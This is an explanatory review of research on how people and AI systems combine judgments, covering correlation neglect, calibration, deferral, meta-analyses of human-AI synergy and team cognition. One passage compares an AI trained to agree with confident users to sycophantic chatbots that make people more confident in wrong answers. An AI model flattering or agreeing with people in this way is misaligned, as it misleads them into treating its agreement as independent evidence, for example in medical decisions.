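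Correlation neglect means treating overlapping evidence as independent. The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann showed in experiments that people do this when they combine information from several sources.

### How different must the errors be?

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a model that estimates how correlated two judges' errors are instead of assuming they are unrelated. In the model, each judge has a hidden score for every possible answer, and the right answer tends to score higher. The correlation between the two judges' scores, ρ, ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1. The model learns ρ and the judges' abilities from cases with known answers, then calculates the most probable answer for new cases.

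Let h be the person's ability and m the machine's, each measured by how far the right answer stands out from random variation in the scores. The ability r of the best possible combination is then given by

r² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)

If the human and the AI each have an ability of 1 and their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), their combined ability, r, is 1.41. It falls to 1.20 when ρ is 0.4 and to 1.08 when ρ is 0.7.

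In a test of the model, 145 people and five image classifiers sorted 4,800 noisy images into 16 categories. The estimated ρ was about 0.4 for a person and a machine, and about 0.7 for two people or two machines. So a person usually gains more from a machine than from a second person of the same ability. But with those values, the formula implies that a person and a machine beat two people only if the machine's ability is at least 79% of the person's, and beat two machines only if the person's ability is at least 79% of the machine's. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that mixed pairs did better only when the difference in accuracy fell within a fairly narrow range.

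Confidence helped the model choose between the human and machine answers. On the noisiest images, it got 63.6% right using only the two answers. Adding people's confidence ratings (low, medium or high) raised this to 68.6%, and adding the machine's probabilities instead raised it to 70.7%. With both, plus information about which categories each judge tended to confuse, it reached 74.8%.

But no one in the experiment saw a machine's answer. The model combined the judgments afterwards, so its results show what a pair could achieve, and a person using an AI may do much worse. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also points out that the theoretical analysis assumes the judges' abilities and ρ are known. In practice someone has to estimate them, and the uncertainty can make the gains harder to achieve.

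### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues studied a person who makes the mistake that the 2022 model avoids. In their theory, a person's gain from an AI is the value of its new information minus a penalty for using that information badly. If the penalty is larger than that value, she does worse with the AI than without it.

The model treats evidence as a pool of separate cues. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If an AI uses 30 cues and the radiologist already has 20 of them, the overlap is two thirds. The model covers estimates of a quantity, such as the size of a tumour, and measures their squared error. It assumes that every cue is equally informative, and that the person knows how accurate she and the AI are but ignores the overlap.

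The table shows the expected squared error when the overlap is two thirds and the person's own cues are as informative as what everyone knew beforehand. Lower values are better.

| AI's evidence relative to hers | Person alone | AI alone | Together, ignoring the overlap | Together, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
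| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.462 | 0.427 |

The weak AI makes her judgments worse, because it mostly repeats what she already knows and she counts that information twice. When the AI matches her, the two together do better than either alone. The strongest AI does better alone than with her. If she allowed for the overlap between what she and the AI know, her combined judgment would be better than either her own or the AI's in every row.

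In general, an AI of any strength helps the person if the overlap is below one half. Above that, a weak AI harms her, and the range of AI ability in which the pair beats either alone becomes narrower. With the figures in the table, that range disappears when the overlap reaches three quarters. Amin and colleagues conclude that a good enough AI will outperform any pair in which the person keeps ignoring the overlap.

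They also argue that the overlap stays about the same as an AI improves, since a better AI draws more cues of both kinds from the same pool. New sensors or new kinds of data could change that. The paper doesn't test these thresholds on data. They follow from its assumptions, so they can't show whether a particular clinic should withdraw its AI.

Later in the year, several of the same researchers applied the theory to data. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) consider yes-or-no decisions and describe a person by two numbers. Awareness is how much of the overlap she allows for. Trust, which here measures reliance, is the weight she gives the AI's log-odds, with 1 as full weight.

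They split the accuracy she loses, compared with a perfect reasoner, into two costs. The correlation-neglect cost is what she would still lose if she gave the AI full weight. The undertrust cost is the further loss from giving it less. They relate these costs to two losses in Guo and colleagues' framework, the correlation-neglect cost to the discrimination loss and the undertrust cost to the reliance loss.

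Undertrust can help someone who ignores the overlap between her evidence and the AI's, because she gives the repeated evidence less weight. If she gives the AI's judgment full weight, a weak AI can harm her once the overlap exceeds a half, but halving that weight raises the threshold to three quarters. However, she also makes less use of a strong AI, so the AI alone overtakes the pair sooner.

Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 answers from 315 online workers in ChatBench, an experiment in which participants answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then saw a response from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI. Workers paired with GPT-4o scored 85.1%, less than the model's own 88.4%. Those paired with Llama scored 79.5%, statistically indistinguishable from Llama's own 78.7%.

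The workers gave the AI only about 28.5% of the weight that a perfect reasoner would. At that weight, an AI would need about 95% confidence to overturn the answer of a worker who was 70% confident. Kong and colleagues simulated a better-calibrated rule that chose between the two answers using the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on the question. The rule raised the GPT-4o pairs' accuracy to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone, and lowered the Llama pairs' accuracy by 1.4 points. It probably did worse with Llama because, unlike the real workers, it could not read and judge Llama's reasoning.

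Some of this apparent undertrust may come from workers' lack of information. The researchers measured the AI's evidence by having it answer each question up to 50 times and counting how often it was right. A worker who saw one response could not have known that figure, so may have been sensible to discount the advice. Hullman and colleagues criticize experiments that leave participants unable to work out the best choice, and their criticism applies here too.

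The data provide little evidence about correlation neglect because the correlation was low, at about 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and reached 0.20 only in mathematics. Kong and colleagues could rule out that workers ignored the correlation completely, but could not tell how much they allowed for it. The theory's prediction that a weak AI makes people worse therefore still needs a test in a field such as radiology, where the doctor and the AI work from the same image.

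### What calibrated probabilities can guarantee

A person usually knows something that separates cases to which a calibrated AI gives the same probability. Suppose an AI gives 100 patches an 80% chance of being a tumour, and 80 of them are. A radiologist is suspicious of 60 of the patches, and 57 of these are tumours. She thinks the other 40 are harmless, but 23 of them are tumours. The AI's 80% is correct on average, but the chance is 95% for the patches she suspects and about 58% for the rest.

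Even if both judges are calibrated, their probabilities alone don't determine what the combined probability should be. A calibrated 70% and a calibrated 80% can justify 90% if the evidence is independent, or 80% if the second judge's evidence includes the first's. Kenny Peng, Nikhil Garg and Jon Kleinberg proved in 2025 that, apart from trivial rules such as always following the same judge, no fixed rule that uses only two calibrated probabilities always does at least as well as the worse judge.

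*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, proposes a condition, human alignment, for an AI's probabilities to be useful to a particular person. The condition is roughly that an outcome must never become less likely when the AI's confidence and the person's confidence in it both rise. If this holds exactly, there is an optimal decision rule in which the person leans further towards an outcome as either confidence increases. If it holds approximately, such a rule is close to optimal.

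To achieve this, they propose calibrating the AI's probabilities separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the AI would give 95% to the patches that the radiologist found suspicious and 58% to the others. This requires her to state her view first. The theorem also proves only that a good rule exists, so she still has to find it.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when software combines the human and AI judgments. It focuses on a method from *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan and colleagues, 2021). For each possible answer, the software multiplies the AI's probability for that answer by how often the person makes her current choice when that answer is correct. It then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Like multiplying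 odds, this method assumes that the person and the AI provide independent evidence.

If the assumption holds, the combined probabilities keep the AI's calibration but lose some of the person's knowledge, because she gives the software only an answer and not her degree of certainty. If the assumption fails, the software double-counts evidence, just as a person would. For example, if the AI had already extracted all the useful information from an image, adding the opinion of someone who had looked at the same image would make the combined probabilities overconfident.

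Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on the noisy images from Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. They varied how well calibrated an image classifier was and combined its predictions with people's answers. The best-calibrated version never produced the best combination. They also combined a classifier for skin-lesion photographs with simulated people. When the simulated person had only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, the best-calibrated classifier produced the best combination. When the simulated person used the same images as the classifier, the worst-calibrated version produced the most accurate combination. So improving an AI's calibration is a safe way to improve this kind of team only if the person brings separate information.

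The AI probabilities that are best for making a decision today may be the wrong ones for teaching people to judge alone. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested novices who practised with an AI that was right about 94% of the time and then worked without it. The experiment presented the AI's probabilities in three ways, and the results show that people don't necessarily learn most from the presentation that best matches the AI's accuracy.

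### Why the most accurate AI may not be the best partner

A team can do better with a less accurate AI than with a more accurate one if the less accurate AI is stronger on the cases people leave to it. Suppose half of a radiologist's scans are clear and half are dense. She reads the clear ones herself, with 90% accuracy, and accepts the AI's reading on the dense ones. An AI that is right on 95% of clear scans and 65% of dense ones averages 80%, and her score with it is (90 + 65) / 2 = 77.5%. An AI that is right on 70% of clear scans and 80% of dense ones averages 75%, but her score with it is (90 + 80) / 2 = 85%.

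An update can cause the same problem. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which a more accurate AI made the team less accurate. Suppose half of a radiologist's scans are clear and half are dense. She has learned to accept the AI on clear scans, where it is right 95% of the time, and to read dense ones herself, with 75% accuracy, so together they are right 85% of the time. An update then improves the AI from 65% to 85% on dense scans but lowers it to 90% on clear ones. The AI's average rises from 80% to 87.5%, but if she keeps her old habits, the pair's accuracy drops to 82.5%. A developer could avoid this by penalising new errors on cases the old version got right, or warn users which cases have changed.

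Developers can also train software to decide whether the AI or the person should handle each case, an approach called learning to defer. To make the fewest errors, the software passes a case to the person whenever she is more likely than the AI to get it right. Online platforms divide the work similarly when software removes obviously prohibited posts and leaves ambiguous ones to human moderators.

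To decide when to defer to a person, the software has to estimate her chance of being right without access to what she knows. A radiologist may read a scan better than the AI because she remembers the patient's surgery, which the software has no record of. The software can only use her average accuracy on similar scans. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, the more expert the person is, the more detail the software needs about her strengths, and software that could predict her judgment perfectly would have little need for her. Deferral also leaves each case to only one of the two, so there is no independent agreement to raise confidence in the answer.

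An AI's confidence is a poor guide to where people do better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared several ways of using people on the cases where an AI had low confidence. The best raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, to 69.3%. The AI was about 20 points more accurate than people on average, and many of the cases it got wrong were hard for people too. In two of the tasks, people's errors differed more from the AI's, and routing cases to people has the best chance of working on tasks like these.

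Another approach is to train an AI adviser to suit how people take advice. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) model this behavior as confidence-gated probabilistic reliance. (Hasan Amin is not the Saurabh Amin of the overlap theory.) In this model, a person keeps her answer when her confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise, she accepts the AI's answer with a probability equal to how often the AI agrees with her when she is confident.

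This creates a conflict between giving her accurate advice and earning her trust. Suppose she is right on half of the cases where she is unsure, and follows the AI on those cases as often as it agrees with her on the confident ones. An AI that is right on 80% of the unsure cases and agrees with her on 90% of the confident ones brings her to 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77% on the unsure cases. An AI that is right on 90% of the unsure cases but agrees with her on only half of the confident ones brings her to 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70%, because she follows its advice less often.

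Amin, Yin and Khanna train two AIs. One learns to agree with the person on cases where she is confident, and the other learns to be right on cases where she is unsure. For each case, the software shows the answer of whichever AI is more confident. They tested this on images of dog breeds and everyday objects, simulating people's decisions from the accuracy and confidence measured in a pilot study.

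| AI | AI alone | Simulated team |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained only for cases where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two AIs, with software choosing between them | 82.6% | 75.1% |

People alone scored 65.1%. The most accurate single AI made the worst of the three teams in the table. The two-AI system made the best team, but it would have scored 7.5 points higher alone. All these results assume that people take advice as the model describes, since nobody in the test received any.

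An AI that learns to agree with confident people resembles the sycophantic chatbots that make people more confident in wrong answers. In the model, this agreement is harmless because a confident person would have kept her answer anyway. But a real radiologist might mistake the AI's agreement for independent evidence and cancel a biopsy.

*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) proposes training AI for the results that people and AI achieve together over a whole project. Most current methods reward single responses that people like. A programmer may prefer to get code at once, for example, but may end up with better software if the AI first asks what she needs. The proposal is a research agenda, and the hard part will be working out which of many steps over several weeks made the final result better or worse.

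### Synergy as a test of integration

Research on combining judgments implies that a person and an AI are integrated into one system if they show synergy, meaning they do better together than either does alone. Testing for synergy requires measuring the person, the AI, and the pair on comparable cases. The pair shows synergy only if it beats the better of the two by more than chance would explain.

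Augmentation requires only that a person do better with the AI than without it, which is a weaker standard than beating both the person and the AI alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains that when the AI is more accurate, a person can meet the weaker standard just by accepting every recommendation. If that is all she does, the only reasons left to involve her are ethical or legal. The ChatBench workers who used GPT-4o gained a great deal from it, but would have gained more by always accepting its answers, so they met only the weaker standard. The people who estimated house prices with photographs did better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone.

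Testing whether a human-AI team does better than either member alone has the advantage of ignoring how well the two appear to work together. A radiologist and her AI pass if their joint readings are better, whether or not she likes using it. But the result also depends on how good the AI is by itself, so a pair can go from passing to failing when a developer releases a much more accurate version, even if the person uses it just as skilfully as before.

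People and AI can also achieve synergy without interacting. Steyvers and colleagues combined the answers of people and image classifiers that had no contact with each other, and the results were better than the combined answers of two people or two classifiers. These pairs count as integrated by this test, although a formula did all the combining.

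## What experiments show about human-AI performance

In theory, a person and an AI can do better together than either does alone if they make different errors and someone can tell whose answer to use. In hundreds of experiments, people have on average done better with an AI's help than without it, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, would have done alone.

### The October 2026 meta-analysis

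A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments into one estimate. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built one that AI agents update on a schedule. The agents search for papers, extract the numbers and recalculate the averages. The figures below come from the run of October 26, 2026.

The researchers began with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. To qualify, a paper had to report a peer-reviewed experiment, in English, that measured how well people did a task with generative AI and without it. An agent looked up the works that each qualifying paper cited and the works that cited it, then repeated this for each new paper that qualified. This produced 15,495 records. Agents kept 2,403 of them after reading titles and abstracts, and 420 after reading the full papers. The 420 papers gave 1,955 effect sizes, because many tested several groups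 or measured several outcomes.

These experiments measured everything from exam marks to working time, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g:

g = (average with AI − average of the baseline) / standard deviation × small-sample correction

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Suppose radiologists on average read 70 of 100 scans correctly alone and 75 with an AI, and the standard deviation is 10. Then g is 0.5 before the correction, which lowers it by about 2% if each group has 20 people. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. But g doesn't show how many errors the AI prevents. If the standard deviation were 5, the same five extra scans would give a g of 1.

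Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people without it (effect size g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). They measured synergy by comparing the pair with whichever of the person and the AI did better alone, and found that the pair did worse (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

The synergy estimate uses only 171 effect sizes, from 54 of the 451 experiments, because the other experiments never tested the AI alone. Researchers who do test it may choose different tasks or systems, so the result may not hold for the rest. The baseline is also slightly too high, because when a person and an AI are equally good, one will still score better by chance, and the pair is compared with that higher score.

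The results also varied widely, and chance differences between samples could not explain about 93% of the variation in augmentation and 94% in synergy. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a particular clinic should expect. Without eight outliers among the 54 synergy experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20 but was still statistically significant. Smaller experiments tended to report larger augmentation, which can happen when researchers don't publish disappointing results, so 0.53 may be somewhat too high.

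The AI agents may also have made errors. A second agent, built on a different company's model, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. But if one paper in ten contained an error, a random sample of 30 would include none of those papers about 4% of the time, and models from different companies may make the same mistakes.

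### Which partner is stronger

The 2026 result agrees with an older one. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used non-generative AI, and all of them also tested the AI on its own. Augmentation was 0.64 and synergy was −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence that the average loss is real.

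The 2024 data also showed a possible improvement over time, with average synergy rising from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in the first half of 2023. The 2026 average does not indicate that this improvement continued with generative AI.

In results published in 2024, the performance of human-AI pairs depended strongly on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the pair outperformed both members (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Averaging the two members' performance cannot explain the gains, because an average never exceeds the better member's performance.

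In more than 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. As an example, they use two tasks from the same experiment in Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*.

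| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On this account, people who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones also couldn't tell when the AI was wrong, so they overrode some of its correct answers, while people who knew birds well could correct its mistakes. The experiment didn't test this hypothesis, and the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, participants had two options for each review, fake or genuine, but ten species to choose from for each bird.

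Cabrera and colleagues scripted the AI's answers to be right on 22 of 30 items in each task, but told participants that it was 90% accurate. Each group had about 25 people. In the bird task, people who saw only the AI's answers did not do significantly better than people without AI. People did better when they also saw a note whenever an item was of a kind the AI often got wrong, such as two similar woodpeckers. Without the note, the AI's answers made people worse at telling those woodpeckers apart. So people needed to know where the AI failed, because knowing about birds was not enough to resist its errors.

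On hotel reviews, people who saw the notes did no better on the flagged reviews than people who didn't, though they could have done better without any skill at spotting fakes. If a note gives the AI's accuracy on one kind of review as 20%, a reader can choose the opposite of the AI's answer and be right 80% of the time. Doing this on the flagged reviews and following the AI on the rest would have given 26 correct answers out of 30, or 87%, so poor judgment of reviews can't fully explain a score of 69%.

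A simpler explanation is that people are reluctant to change their minds. Suppose a radiologist and her AI are both right on 60 of 100 scans and both wrong on 10. On the remaining 30, only one of them is right. She switches to the AI's answer on 40% of the scans where only the AI is right, and keeps her own on 90% of the scans where only she is right. The table shows her score when the AI is the more accurate of the two and when she is.

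| Stronger partner | Only the AI is right | Only she is right | She alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20 | 10 | 70 | 80 | 77 |
| Radiologist | 10 | 20 | 80 | 70 | 82 |

She is no better at judging the AI's answers in the second row than in the first, but she does better with the AI than either does alone only in the second. She is just as reluctant to change her answer in both rows, which lowers her accuracy a little when she is usually right and a lot when she isn't. If this happens in the experiments, telling people how much better the AI is might help more than training them in the task.

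The gain when the person is stronger may also be smaller with generative AI. In the 2026 data, people with AI beat people without it by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when the person was. When the person is stronger, this comparison also tests for synergy, because a pair that outperforms the person alone also outperforms the AI alone.

### Dividing the work

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then chose an answer. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that experiments with some division of labour, in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, had higher augmentation (p = 0.005) and higher synergy (p = 0.031) than those without. Higher synergy can still mean a smaller loss rather than a gain.

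A p-value of 0.031 means that a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if division of labour made no difference. But the researchers tested many features of the experiments, one at a time, without correcting for the number of tests. Twenty tests of features that don't matter would produce about one p-value below 0.05 on average. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as using more experienced participants. The researchers therefore treat the finding as a hypothesis for future experiments.

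The 2024 analysis had only four effect sizes with a division of labour set in advance, from three experiments. Their average synergy was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. Vaccaro and colleagues describe all three:

- Physical therapists gave an AI feedback on the features it used to assess a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI alone and 75% for the therapists alone.
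- An AI classified the images on which it expected to be more confident than a person, and passed on the rest. Together they were right on 84%, compared with 75% for the AI and 67% for people.
- An AI drafted summaries of online posts and people edited them. The results scored 5.5 out of 7 for quality, which was better than the AI's own summaries (4.7) but worse than those people wrote from scratch (5.8).

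The first two divisions of labor gave each partner a task it did well. In the third, the AI wrote the draft even though people were the better writers.

A planned division of labour can also leave people with little to do. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked 416 online raters to judge material such as factual claims and AI agents' plans, some of them unsafe. In one condition, an AI split each item into subtasks, answered those it was confident about, and left the others to the rater. But on a set of questions about different cultures, the AI filled in 96% of the subtasks and left the rater none to answer in 86.5% of sessions, so the raters were mostly reviewing its work.

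With this kind of help, the accuracy of three raters' most common answer rose from 62.5% to 64.5% across all 3,957 items, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items that the AI got wrong by itself. The raters agreed with the AI more, which improved their overall accuracy but meant that they corrected fewer of its errors. Shi and colleagues did not design this as a controlled comparison, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the change.

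### Feedback and explanations

People can learn when to trust an AI only if they find out which answers were correct. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reread all 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included a condition with this feedback. In a typical experiment, people completed 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no such feedback.

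Berger and colleagues then re-estimated synergy with and without feedback. The table gives g and the range that, under their model, has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

| Experiments | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Those where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the right answers. A radiologist who learns that the AI was wrong each time it pointed to a scratch on the image can discount that explanation next time. If she never learns whether the AI was right, a plausible explanation may only make her more likely to agree with it.

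The evidence for this is weak. The estimate of 0.30 rests on 24 effect sizes, and its range includes zero. No experiment in the set gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the comparison is between experiments that may differ in other ways. Of the 98 effect sizes with feedback, 36 come from the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, who picked an AI about as accurate as the participants, which makes synergy easier to achieve. Berger and colleagues checked whether other features of the experiments could explain the pattern, and its direction held in all 12 checks. One of those features was which partner was stronger, but the data don't record by how much.

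Berger and colleagues also looked at three experiments that had published each participant's answers in order. Participants learned to follow a better-performing AI, but only when something on the screen helped them tell good advice from bad. This fits Hullman and colleagues' criticism that many experiments leave participants unable to work out the best choice. Averages over a whole session may also hide learning, because they include the early mistakes. Feedback would be harder to provide in a clinic than in a laboratory, because clinicians often learn the right answer much later.

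The two meta-analyses seem to disagree about explanations. In the 2024 meta-analysis, synergy was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without, and augmentation was 0.62 with them and 0.65 without. Neither difference was significant. In the 2026 one, augmentation was higher when the AI explained its answers (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues report no such benefit for synergy, so the 2026 finding doesn't show that explanations help people beat the AI. An explanation that only makes people accept an AI's answers more often will raise augmentation whenever the AI is the stronger partner, as it often was. The explanations may also have changed, because a language model can write out its reasoning, whereas many older systems only highlighted words or parts of an image.

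### Objections to judging a team by relative accuracy

A human-AI pair achieves synergy when it outperforms both the human and the AI working alone, so it can achieve synergy and still perform badly. If a doctor and an AI are each right 40% of the time and together reach 45%, they meet this standard but still get most diagnoses wrong. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) raise this as one of four objections to judging human-AI teams by synergy in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. They also object that the standard lacks a clear theory, that researchers can apply it only once they know the right answers, and that it ignores both the size of the gain and the resources it requires.

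No human-AI pair can beat a perfect AI, so synergy is impossible, even though a person who always defers to that AI will be right every time. Ferrario and colleagues mention loosening the test so that a pair passes if it does no worse than its better member. But then anyone who accepts everything the AI recommends would pass, and the test would no longer show that the person contributes anything.

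One proposal considers a patient, judge or manager who has to decide whether to accept a conclusion that a person and an AI reached together. It applies the philosophical idea that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually gives good results. On this view, a record of synergy is one piece of evidence that the process is reliable. Other evidence includes whether researchers validated the AI for this kind of case, whether staff are trained in its weaknesses, and whether someone monitors the results after each update.

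Ferrario and colleagues illustrate the cost of synergy with a forensic laboratory that compares voices on robbery calls with those of suspects. The examiner and the software usually agree, and working through the remaining cases together improves accuracy only slightly. But every extra step takes up a scarce expert's time and has to withstand questioning in court, so delays build up. They suggest subtracting the cost from the gain:

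net gain = gain over the better member − λ × cost

λ is the smallest gain an institution would accept per unit of extra time or other resources. Suppose a radiologist and her AI together make two fewer errors per 100 scans than the better of the two would alone, but take 50 minutes longer. If the clinic wants at least one error avoided for every 30 extra minutes, λ is 1/30 and the net gain is 2 − 50/30, or about 0.3 errors, so the extra time is just worthwhile. If it wanted one error avoided for every 20 minutes, the net gain would be −0.5 errors.

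The experimental results still hold for the narrower question they address, but these objections show why a hospital shouldn't choose or reject a system on synergy alone. Judging the reliability of the process also has a drawback, because two assessors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence, whereas a comparison of error rates gives them one answer. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, likewise want researchers to evaluate more than accuracy, including whether people keep their skills and can still make up their own minds.

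### When the AI is far stronger

Synergy becomes harder to achieve as AI improves. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a review of research on chess, describes how a person has fewer and fewer chances to improve on a superior program's choice but can still make it worse. Suppose an AI is right on 990 of 1,000 scans. A radiologist who corrects all ten errors but overrides 2% of the correct answers would end up with about 20 errors instead of ten.

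One response is to ask people only about the cases where the AI is weak. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini model. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, and individual people averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority answer of several people. When people judged those sentences and the AI judged the others, accuracy rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when the people also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict.

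This shows that synergy is possible even when the AI is clearly stronger overall. But the gain from showing people evidence disappeared as they got better with practice, and help that included the AI's verdict began to do harm. The method also needs a confidence score that identifies the AI's weak cases. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination afterwards, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. Always choosing correctly between the people's answer and the AI's would have given 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for the AI alone. The possible gain is probably smaller on ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose tasks on which AI did poorly.

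Whether the pair outperforms the AI also depends on how serious the errors are. In the example of 1,000 scans, suppose one of the AI's ten errors is a missed tumour that does as much harm as 100 unnecessary recalls, and the other nine are unnecessary recalls. The AI alone then does 109 units of harm. The radiologist's 20 new errors do only 20 if all of them are unnecessary recalls, so the pair is less accurate but much safer. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about high-stakes work and recommend measures that account for how serious each kind of error is. This argument justifies including a person only if she catches the rare, serious errors. An experiment with 30 cases per person can hardly show that she does.

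People can have a useful role beside a much stronger AI only if someone decides what that role is. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review of AI systems that do research, suggests deciding case by case who is more competent, who has information the other lacks, when to accept the AI's answer automatically, and when to run a physical experiment because the two disagree. The review contrasts this with keeping a person "ceremonially 'in the loop'". Shi and colleagues propose that AIs should supply evidence and tests that let people check answers they could not have produced themselves. The fact-checking results support this proposal, but the participants could still judge the hardest sentences better than the AI could. It is not known whether the approach would work for someone who is worse than the AI at every kind of case.

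## Shared knowledge in human-AI teams

Comparing scores can show that a radiologist and her AI do worse together than the AI does alone, but not why. Perhaps she thinks the AI checks for small calcium deposits when it doesn't, or the AI sorts her scans by urgency while she assumes they are in random order. Psychologists who study teams look for the cause of such failures in what the members know. Team cognition is the knowing, deciding and coordinating that a team does as a whole. According to the older account of it, a team works because its members have compatible knowledge and can anticipate one another. According to a later theory, team cognition lies in how the members interact.

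### What team members need to know

A shared mental model is team members' compatible knowledge of the task and of one another. It covers goals, procedures, equipment, and the members' roles and skills. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that this knowledge need not be identical. A surgeon and an anaesthetist can know different things, and even disagree, if they understand their differences well enough to coordinate.

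Researchers can measure how similar two people's mental models are by asking each person to rate how closely pairs of concepts, such as "dense tissue" and "second reading", are related, and then correlating the ratings. They may also compare the ratings with an expert's, because a whole team can share a false belief, such as that a faulty scanner works. Asking members how well they think they understand one another is easier, but it measures only their impression.

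Team situation awareness is a team's understanding of what is happening in the current case, what it means and what will probably happen next. Researchers can measure it by pausing a simulated emergency, blanking the screens and questioning the team. They can also infer it from whether the team takes the right actions at the right time.

Transactive memory is knowing who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner developed the idea in the 1980s, partly from work on couples. One partner might remember relatives' birthdays and the other when the car needs servicing, and because each knows what to ask the other, the couple remembers more than either would alone. Kyle Lewis later measured transactive memory in teams by specialisation (members know different things), credibility (they trust each other's knowledge) and coordination (they combine what they know smoothly). *When curiosity counts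 more* says that credibility saves time because people who trust a colleague's expertise check less.

All-human teams with shared knowledge tend to perform better. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 231 correlations from 65 studies and found that team cognition was strongly related to how teams work together and how well they perform. *Teamwork doesn't just happen* (Grote and Kozlowski, 2023) lists a pooled correlation of 0.42 between information sharing and team performance, which would account for about 18% of the differences in performance between teams. But team members may also come to understand each other because their team succeeds.

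It is less clear whether members need similar knowledge or different but complementary knowledge, as in transactive memory. In the 2010 analysis, complementary knowledge better predicted both teamwork and performance. When Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) updated that analysis, complementary knowledge still predicted teamwork better, but similar knowledge predicted performance better. This matters for human-AI teams because a person and an AI can more easily have different knowledge than the same knowledge. *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), which pooled 107 studies, found that shared knowledge matters most when a team has little else, such as good leadership or technology, to help it perform.

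### Higher scores, weaker sense of a team

McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021), in *Who/What is My Teammate?*, studied teams of three in a simulation called NeoCITIES. The players run the police, fire and hazardous-materials services of a fictional city, and many events need vehicles from more than one service. A tanker collision, for example, needs a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck. Teams score more for sending the right vehicles quickly.

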